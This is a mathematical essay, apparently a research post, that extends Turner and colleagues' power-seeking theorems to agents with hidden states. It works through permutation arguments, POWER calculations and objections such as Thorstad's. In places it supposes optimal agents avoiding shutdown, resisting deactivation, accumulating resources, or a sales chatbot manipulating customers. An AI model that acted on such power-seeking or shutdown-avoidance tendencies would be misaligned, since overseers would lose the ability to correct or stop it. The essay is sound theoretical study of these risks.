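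Turner replied in *MDPs are not subjective* that the modeller can't choose the state space freely, because it follows from how the agent encodes its observations and actions and from how the task works. For example, Turner says we can check whether the agent's encoding in Pac-Man secretly splits the "game over" screen into 5 googolplex different final states, and that it does not. If it did, we could write reward functions that tell those states apart, most goals would favour dying, and optimal policies would tend to head for the ghost.

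In the discussion under the forum version, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, a commenter named Adam agreed that an interface fixes the model, but said that the choice of interface is then subjective. He gave the example of describing Pac-Man with only three states, the start, the ghost and "live happily ever after", so that staying alive no longer keeps more options open. He thought that a good model has to balance simplicity against performance, which rules out both his own description and Ofer's. Turner answered that the encoding need not be unique. To predict what the agents we build will do, he said, we can list the encodings we might give them, choose a distribution of goals for each, and apply the theory. He thought it plausible that the choice of encoding makes little difference in practice, but did not claim to have shown it.

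Ofer then described a chatbot that sells things, whose state is all the text written so far. If the text includes messages sent after the customer has closed the window, POWER is the same in every state. Turner agreed but saw no problem, because nothing in that process can take away the agent's ability to write, so most goals give the agent nothing to protect. Ofer objected that a capable chatbot rewarded for each sale might still do best by manipulating the customer and seizing resources. Turner replied that one such goal doesn't show that most goals favour that behaviour. Ofer wanted to give more weight to simple reward functions, since people are likely to use those.

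Turner pointed out that unrolling a process into a tree doesn't change which policies are optimal for the original goals. If a goal's reward didn't depend on the blog before, it still doesn't in the tree, so many branches get the same reward. POWER becomes equal everywhere only if we also draw a new, independent reward for every version of the blog. Similarly, in the irrelevant coin example, moving to the belief process caused no problem until we drew a separate reward for each belief.

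The two sides therefore agree on the mathematics and disagree about which goals to average over. Turner is right that a theory of what agents will do should use the goals people could give them, and that which goals those are is partly an empirical question. Giving each state an independent reward is a convenient default, but neither side shows that real goals resemble this.

Turner adds in a footnote that he thinks the same point holds for POMDPs. Adam thought that his own objection was stronger there, because the modeller has more freedom over observations. The hidden states are a further problem, because the agent's encodings fix what it sees and does but not the states themselves. Suppose that each outcome behind the two doors comes in two versions that the agent can neither choose between nor tell apart, and that each version has its own uniform reward. The rewards for $x$ and $y$ become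 averages of two numbers. The blind agent's POWER is still 1/2, but the informed agent's falls from 2/3 to 37/60, and it approaches 1/2 as the number of versions grows. The agent's sensors and actions are the same in all these models, which differ in whether whoever assigns the reward can tell the versions apart, as a supervisor might with a camera that the agent doesn't have.

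## Carrying a power-seeking theorem over to a problem with hidden states

With goals defined as rewards on hidden states, we can ask whether the theorems of Turner and colleagues also hold for agents that don't see the state, a question they left for future work. The core of their argument carries over because it compares vectors of numbers, and the comparison works the same way whether or not the agent could see the state when choosing among them. However, the argument's main premise is a symmetry between two sets of options, which uncertainty about the state often breaks.

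### The permutation argument

Suppose an agent can take one of two actions. Let $A$ be the set of visit distributions it can still produce after the first, and $B$ the set it can still produce after the second. For a goal with reward vector $r$, a visit distribution $f$ is worth $f\cdot r$. An involution $\phi$ is a relabelling that swaps some pairs of states and leaves the others unchanged. Applying it to a vector swaps the corresponding entries. $B$ contains a copy of $A$ if some involution $\phi$ turns every vector in $A$ into a vector in $B$, written $\phi\cdot A\subseteq B$.

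The main example in the 2021 paper has two rooms with two states each. In the left room, the agent can stay in the lower state, or visit the upper one and come straight back. In the right room, it can stay in either state or move between them. Swapping the two lower states with each other, and the two upper states with each other, turns staying below and going back and forth in the left room into the same behaviors in the right room. The right room therefore contains a copy of the left room, plus the option to move up and stay there, which the left room lacks.

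To see why a copy matters, take a goal $r$ for which the best option in $A$ is strictly better than the best in $B$, and swap its rewards using the same involution. Relabelling an option and a goal together leaves the value unchanged, so $(\phi f)\cdot(\phi r) = f\cdot r$. This gives

$$\max_{f\in B} f\cdot(\phi r)\;\ge\;\max_{f\in A} f\cdot r\;>\;\max_{f\in B} f\cdot r\;\ge\;\max_{f\in A} f\cdot(\phi r).$$

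The first inequality holds because $B$ contains $\phi f$ for every $f$ in $A$. The last holds for the same reason, since $f\cdot(\phi r) = (\phi f)\cdot r$. So $B$ is strictly better for the swapped goal. Every version of a goal that favours $A$ has a partner that favours $B$, and no two versions share a partner. Leaving out ties, at least half of the versions therefore favour $B$, which is what "most goals" means here.

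If the agent has options besides $A$ and $B$, the swap may change their value too. Suppose one door leads to outcome $u$, a second leads to $v$, and a third leads to $v$ or $w$ with equal probability. The second door's only option is a copy of the first's. But if the rewards are 10, 9 and 0, the first door is optimal for three of the six ways to assign them to the outcomes, and the second for only two. Swapping $u$ and $v$ turns the third door's lottery into one over $u$ and $w$, which the agent doesn't have. To compare how often two actions are optimal among all options, we therefore need an involution that maps the whole set of options onto itself.

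### Three theorems for visible states

Proposition 6.6 of the 2021 paper applies this argument to POWER. If the visit distributions available from state $s$ include a copy of those available from $s'$, then $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ under most versions of every bounded distribution of goals, at every discount rate. The copy only has to cover the undominated visit distributions from $s'$, those that are uniquely best for some goal and discount rate. If $s$ also has an undominated option outside the copy, the same claim with $s$ and $s'$ swapped is false whenever $\gamma$ is strictly between 0 and 1.

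Proposition 6.9 concerns actions. Suppose the options after action $a$ contain a copy of the options after $a'$. Then two conclusions follow, each with its own condition:

- Action $a$ seeks at least as much POWER as $a'$ for most distributions, if $a'$ cannot lead back to the present state.
- Action $a$ is at least as likely to be optimal as $a'$ for most distributions, if the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only through those actions or others with identical effects. The third door in the example above breaks this condition, because it can also lead to $v$.

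Theorem 6.13 covers agents that care only about their long-run average reward. For such an agent, only the share of time it eventually spends in each state matters. Turner and colleagues call these shares a recurrent state distribution. If one set of these distributions contains a copy of another, and the other undominated distributions share no states with either set, then the larger set is at least as likely to contain an optimal distribution for most goals. So these agents tend not to stay forever in any particular state, even when they could. A robot may pass through the centre of a room, but for most goals it will not idle there. It can't pass through a terminal state without staying, so for most goals it does better to avoid terminal states altogether.

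The theorem only describes where agents end up, so they may still take the detours described earlier. When two actions lead to separate sets of long-run distributions and one set contains a copy of the other, the action leading to the larger set gives the agent more POWER and tends to be optimal.

These comparisons are valid only in pairs. For most goals the right room beats the left, and for most goals the left room beats a terminal state. It doesn't follow that most goals rank all three in that order, because different versions of a goal may make up the majority in each comparison.

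### Writing a hidden-state problem in the same form

An agent with belief $b$ that follows plan $p$ doesn't know which state it starts in, so its visit distribution is an average over the possible starting states:

$$f^{p,b} = \sum_s b(s)\,f^{p,s}, \qquad V^*_R(b) = \max_p\; f^{p,b}\cdot r.$$

The agent uses the same plan $p$ for every starting state, because it can distinguish the states only through its observations. If it could see the state, it could choose a separate plan for each $s$.

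These visit distributions are closely related to the alpha-vectors used to compute optimal value. For a fixed goal $r$, the alpha-vector $\alpha_p$ gives the value of plan $p$ from each starting hidden state, so we can use it to evaluate the plan at any belief. The visit distribution $f^{p,b}$ gives the time the plan spends in each hidden state when the starting belief is $b$, so we can use it to evaluate the plan for any goal. Since $\alpha_p(s) = f^{p,s}\cdot r$, the two calculations give the same value, $\alpha_p\cdot b = f^{p,b}\cdot r$.

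The procedure for carrying over a theorem is as follows:

1. For each action we want to compare, list the visit distributions over hidden states that plans starting with that action can produce from the present belief.
2. Look for an involution of the hidden states that turns every vector on one list into a vector on the other.
3. If the agent has further options, or doesn't always choose the best one, check that the involution maps the full set of options onto itself.
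4. Check that the lists are finite, or that the agent optimises with $\gamma$ below 1.
5. Count how many separate copies the larger list contains, and apply the theorem below.

A quick test for step 2 is to sort each vector's entries by size and compare the lists. Relabelling only reorders the entries, so two vectors can match only if their sorted lists are identical.

Step 5 uses Theorem A.13 of Turner and Tadepalli, which covers every decision rule whose probability of choosing an option depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. Examples are always choosing the best option, always choosing the worst, choosing at random among options whose expected utility is above a threshold, and Boltzmann choice, in which the probability of an option grows exponentially with its expected utility.

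Suppose $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$, and each involution maps the full set of options onto itself and leaves the other copies where they are. Then for any goal, the versions of the goal that make the agent more likely to choose from $B$ than from $A$ are at least $n$ times as numerous as those that do the reverse. So the agent is at least as likely to choose from $B$ as from $A$ under at least $n/(n+1)$ of the versions.

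Since the reward for a belief is the average of the rewards for hidden states, every plan's expected reward is the dot product of $r$ with a vector that has one entry for each hidden state, and the theorem applies to choices among plans. This is no longer true for other belief-dependent rewards. For goals about histories, the vectors would need one entry for each history.

### A blind agent with nine states

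We can test the procedure on an agent that never observes anything. It starts in a hallway. Going left takes it to a room where any move leads to $x_3$ or $y_3$ with equal probability. Going right takes it to a room with two doors. One door leads to $x_1$ or $y_1$ with equal probability, and the other leads to $x_2$ or $y_2$ with equal probability. The six outcomes are terminal states, so there are nine states including the hallway and the two rooms.

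The agent knows which room it is in, because it remembers its own move, but it never learns which outcome it got. Let it care only about its long-run average reward, so that only the outcomes matter. Going left gives it one lottery, and going right gives it two:

$$A = \big\{\tfrac12 x_3 + \tfrac12 y_3\big\}, \qquad B = \big\{\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 y_1,\;\; \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 y_2\big\}.$$

Swapping $x_3$ with $x_1$ and $y_3$ with $y_1$ exchanges the left lottery with the first one on the right and leaves the second one on the right unchanged. A similar swap exchanges the left lottery with the second one on the right. So $B$ contains two copies of $A$, and going right is at least as good as going left for at least two thirds of the versions of every goal.

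For example, a goal might give 10 to one of the six outcomes and 0 to the others. Of the six versions of this goal, the two that reward $x_3$ or $y_3$ favour left and the other four favour right. A Boltzmann agent with a temperature of 1 goes left with probability 98.7% for those two and right with probability 99.3% for the other four. An agent that picks one of the three lotteries at random goes right two thirds of the time for every version.

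With independent uniform rewards, the left room has POWER 1/2, because the agent has no choice there. The right room has POWER 37/60, or about 0.617, which is the expected value of the better of two even lotteries.

When $\gamma$ is below 1, the rooms' own rewards count as well, so an involution that matches the left option with one on the right must also swap the two rooms. It then turns the other right-hand option into a visit to the left room followed by $x_2$ or $y_2$, which the agent cannot do. The whole set therefore does not map onto itself, and the guarantee of two thirds no longer holds. The simpler argument that compares only the best options in $A$ and $B$ still works, so going right is at least as good for at least half of the versions. When $\gamma$ is close to 0, the rooms' rewards almost entirely determine which direction is better, and for a goal that gives the rooms different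 rewards, the versions split almost exactly evenly between left and right. Each room's POWER is the same at every discount rate, because POWER subtracts the reward for being in the room.

### Why we permute states and not beliefs

The blind agent's belief process looks like a simple tree with visible states, in which going left leads to one final belief and going right leads to a choice of two. As with the irrelevant coin, applying the original theorem directly to this tree by treating beliefs as states would give each belief its own independent reward, and the right room would have POWER 2/3 instead of the correct 37/60.

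This mistake can also reverse which action most versions of a goal favour. Change the problem so that going left leads to $x_3$ for certain, leaving the right side as it was. The tree of beliefs has the same shape, so relabelling beliefs still implies that two thirds of versions favour going right. But suppose the rewards for the five possible outcomes are 10, 9, 7, 1 and 0 in some order. Going left is better whenever $x_3$ has reward 10 or 9, and also when it has reward 7, unless 10 and 9 are behind the same door on the right. Of the 120 versions, 64 favour going left and 56 favour going right.

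Step 2 would have prevented the error. The left option now has a single entry of 1, while each option on the right has two entries of 1/2, so no relabelling of hidden states turns one into the other. Going right still gives more POWER, 37/60 against 1/2, and is better for 37/60 of goals when rewards are independent and uniform. But both results are for this one distribution, and the example shows that the same isn't true for the versions of every goal.

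### When the odds don't match

Smaller changes also break the symmetry. If the odds on the right of the original nine-state problem are 60/40 instead of 50/50, one door gives $x_1$ with probability 0.6 and $y_1$ with probability 0.4, and the other does the same with $x_2$ and $y_2$. The left option then has entries 0.5 and 0.5, while the right options have entries 0.6 and 0.4. No relabelling matches them, so Theorem A.13 doesn't apply.

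The average gain remains. With independent uniform rewards, the left room still has POWER 1/2, and the right room has 418/675, or about 0.619. The right room's figure is slightly higher than before because the value of a 60/40 lottery varies more with the goal than the value of a 50/50 lottery does. Going right is better for about 67% of goals. Under any distribution of goals that treats the six outcomes alike, the left room's average value is the mean reward, since the agent has no choice there. The right room's average value is at least as high, since either door alone is worth the mean reward on average. So for such distributions we can prove that going right doesn't lower the average, but not that most versions of every goal favour it.

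Turner and colleagues warn that irregular randomness can make the similarity condition in Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy, and they leave "almost similar" sets to future work. Hidden states make irregular randomness much more common, because every visit distribution depends on the agent's belief. An agent at the two doors that is 80% sure of heads has lotteries with entries of 0.8 and 0.2. These match the lotteries in another room only if the agent is exactly 80% sure of the relevant fact there too. Even if the world is perfectly symmetric, one unreliable reading in one room can break the match.

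### A free observation needs no relabelling

Suppose the agent receives a free observation $o$ before it acts. It can then follow a different plan $p_o$ after each observation, which gives the visit distribution

$$\sum_o P(o)\,f^{p_o,\,b_o}.$$

As in Good's argument, the agent can follow the same plan whatever it observes, so the visit distributions available to it include all those available without the observation. The larger set therefore contains a copy of the smaller one, and the involution is the identity on states.

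Turner and Tadepalli note in a footnote that their definition of $n$ copies lets us use the identity as often as we like. A set that includes $A$ therefore contains $n$ copies of $A$ for every $n$. By the theorem, at least $n$ times as many versions of a goal favour the larger set as favour the smaller one, for every $n$. A goal has only finitely many versions, so none favour the smaller set. "Most goals" becomes "every goal", which is the no-loss claim again. Tarsney's result about nested sets of lotteries rests on the same inclusion.

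For an agent that doesn't optimise, the conclusion implies only that its choice is at least as likely to come from the larger set as from a part of it, which is true by definition. If an agent always picks the worst option, seeing the coin at the two doors lowers its average reward from 1/2 to 1/3, the average of the smaller of two uniform rewards.

Combining relabelling with inclusion also gives a result about seeking information. Suppose a corridor forks towards two rooms, each with its own hidden coin, two doors and two outcomes. In the right room the agent sees the coin before choosing a door, and in the left room it doesn't. We swap each outcome on the left with its counterpart on the right, along with the corresponding room and coin states. In the left room the agent can only open a fixed door, and the swap turns this into ignoring the coin and opening a fixed door in the right room,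 which is one of the options there. So most goals favour the room where the agent sees the coin.

Here most goals, but not all, favour the room on the right, where the agent sees the coin, because the two rooms lead to different outcomes. A goal that rates both outcomes on the left above both on the right favours the left room, however little the agent can see there. With independent uniform rewards and $\gamma$ close to 1, going left is better when the average of its two rewards exceeds the larger reward on the right. This happens for 7/24 of goals, so the other 17/24, or about 71%, favour the right room.

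The argument works for any two regions that are relabelled copies of each other apart from their sensors, as long as the agent's beliefs on entering them correspond. If one region's sensor ranks at least as high as the other's in the Blackwell order, an agent there can imitate any plan from the other region by adding noise to its readings. For most goals, an optimal agent therefore does at least as well in the region with the better sensor.

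### What is kept and what is lost

The original theorems assume finitely many states and finitely many policies, each of which assigns one action to each state. A belief process has infinitely many states, so relabelling them would give a goal infinitely many versions, and "at least half of them" would have no clear meaning. We avoid this problem by describing options as visit distributions over the hidden states. These are vectors with one entry per hidden state, so a goal still has finitely many versions.

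Policies are harder to carry over, because an agent that cannot see the state may need to remember what it observed. If the number of moves is fixed, there are finitely many plans, and Theorem A.13 applies as stated. If the number of moves is unlimited, there are infinitely many plans, and rules such as "pick at random from the options above a threshold" no longer have a clear meaning. For an optimal agent, however, the inequalities in the permutation argument require only that each set of options have a best element. If there are finitely many actions and observations, discounting guarantees this, because actions in the distant future hardly affect the total reward.

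Without discounting, there may be no best element. Suppose the agent at the two doors may read the 80% sensor as often as it likes before it opens a door, and cares only about its long-run average reward, so delay doesn't lower its reward. Following the majority of one, three or five reports gives the right door 80%, 89.6% and 94.2% of the time, respectively. Further readings can always improve the odds, but no finite number gives certainty, and an agent that reads forever never opens a door. If a goal rates one outcome above the other and above standing at the doors, every plan that opens a door is worse than some plan that reads for longer. No policy is optimal, so Theorem 6.13 doesn't apply. An agent with memory may not even have long-run shares of time in each state. If it spends 1 step in one state, then 10 in another, then 100 back in the first, and so on, the shares never settle.

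Applying the theorem doesn't require computing the best plan, which is often impossible, as Bork and colleagues' remark about undecidable problems suggests. It is enough that some swap of hidden states turns the transition and observation probabilities after one action into those for some of the agent's moves after the other, and that the same swap turns the agent's belief after the first action into its belief after the second. The agent can then imitate, after the second action, any plan it might have followed after the first. We can check both conditions by comparing finite tables of probabilities.

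| Feature of the theorems for visible states | What is kept with hidden states | What is lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finitely many states to relabel | Relabelling the hidden states | Relabelling beliefs, of which there are infinitely many |
| Finitely many policies without memory | All results when the number of moves is fixed, and the basic comparison for optimal agents when $\gamma$ is below 1 | Most results for agents that don't optimise, when there is no last move |
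| Long-run average reward | Results for problems in which every plan reaches a terminal state within a fixed number of moves | Theorem 6.13 in general, since a best policy may not exist |
| Exact symmetry between options | Results for options whose probabilities match exactly, including those that come from the belief | Results for nearly matching options, such as 50/50 and 60/40 |
| Optimal policies that we can compute | Checking for symmetry in the model's tables | Any general method for finding the best plan |
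| "Most goals" | "Every goal" for a free observation | Any such guarantee when looking closes off options and no copy exists |

Turner and Tadepalli also say they don't see how to apply their main theorem about retargetable decision-making to problems with infinitely many hidden states. The procedure here doesn't solve this, because it needs a vector with one entry per state and a finite number of ways to relabel the states.

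### Whether the theorems predict behaviour

Turner and colleagues draw conclusions about real systems from their results, suggesting that agents that maximise average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that when $\gamma$ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. The procedure above would extend such claims to agents with limited information, so objections to those claims matter here too.

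Thorstad argues that the theorems don't support the claim the argument about catastrophe needs, which is that agents will pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control. The theorems support at most a tendency to keep options open and avoid shutdown. That tendency would help explain why people couldn't easily stop such an agent, but not why it would set out to disempower them. POWER measures how well an agent can achieve whatever it wants, so even an agent that wants to save whales benefits from having more of it. The same is true of information, since most goals, including most versions of a harmless goal, favour the room where the agent sees the coin.

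His second objection is a thought experiment that replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step but can never leave the network. If the network is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the same theorem most goals favour entering Dreamland. If Turner and colleagues accept this, engineers have an easy way to make agents safe. If they reply that a sensible agent would treat all of Dreamland's states alike, they give up the counting argument that made shutdown look unattractive.

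Turner's reply to Ofer about state spaces is a partial answer. The count depends on which states the agent's possible goals can tell apart, which is an empirical question for any given system. So counting states alone doesn't determine what agents will do. Hidden states add a further condition. If the agent drifts through Dreamland at random and can't choose where to go, it has only one visit distribution there. With independent uniform rewards, Dreamland then has POWER 1/2 however large it is, the same as a single shutdown state.

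The most direct objection to the permutation argument is that an agent acts on the goal it has, so the other versions of that goal don't affect what it does. Thorstad compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Swapping the values he places on these two outcomes would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding more crimes to his options would increase the number of swaps that lead to crime without making any of those swaps more likely.

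Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, had already made the related point that the theorems assume almost nothing about how people choose goals for their systems, and so show at most that designers need to exercise some judgment. Thorstad also objects that such models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand the reasons against doing so. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some versions of a goal may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but they add that it may be hard to specify a reward that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

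In his 2023 note, quoted earlier, Turner also wrote that reward functions aren't goals and that real policies aren't optimal. In training, reward usually provides the signal that adjusts a network's parameters, so a network trained on a reward function may not pursue that reward.

The work on retargetability, which drops the assumption of optimality, answers some of these objections. Its parameter can be any setting that people change to redirect the system, including a reward function used only for training, and need not be a goal the agent holds. The theorem doesn't apply to a system that does the same thing under every setting, because such a system isn't retargetable.

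Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects items. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to learn to leave the first room under any reward for items they consider, so changing the reward can't redirect it to other rooms. Suppose a better algorithm can also reach the next three rooms, which contain a sword, and that the first room contains only a key. If each item has a different positive reward and the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping those two rewards in training would make the agent leave to get the sword. They speculate that more capable training methods will generally be easier to redirect, and so will show stronger tendencies towards outcomes that require power.

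This reply deals with the assumption of optimality and much of Turner's complaint about reward, though it relies on an untested guess about how training shapes what agents do. It doesn't answer the objection about designers, because it still counts settings without estimating how likely people are to choose each one. In the nine-state problem, at least two thirds of the versions of any goal favour going right. That would be a prediction if someone picked a version at random, but a designer who wants $x_3$ will reward $x_3$, and an optimal agent with that goal will go left. Turner and Tadepalli list cases in which their results aren't worrying or don't apply, including a system whose aims match human interests and one that nobody can retarget.
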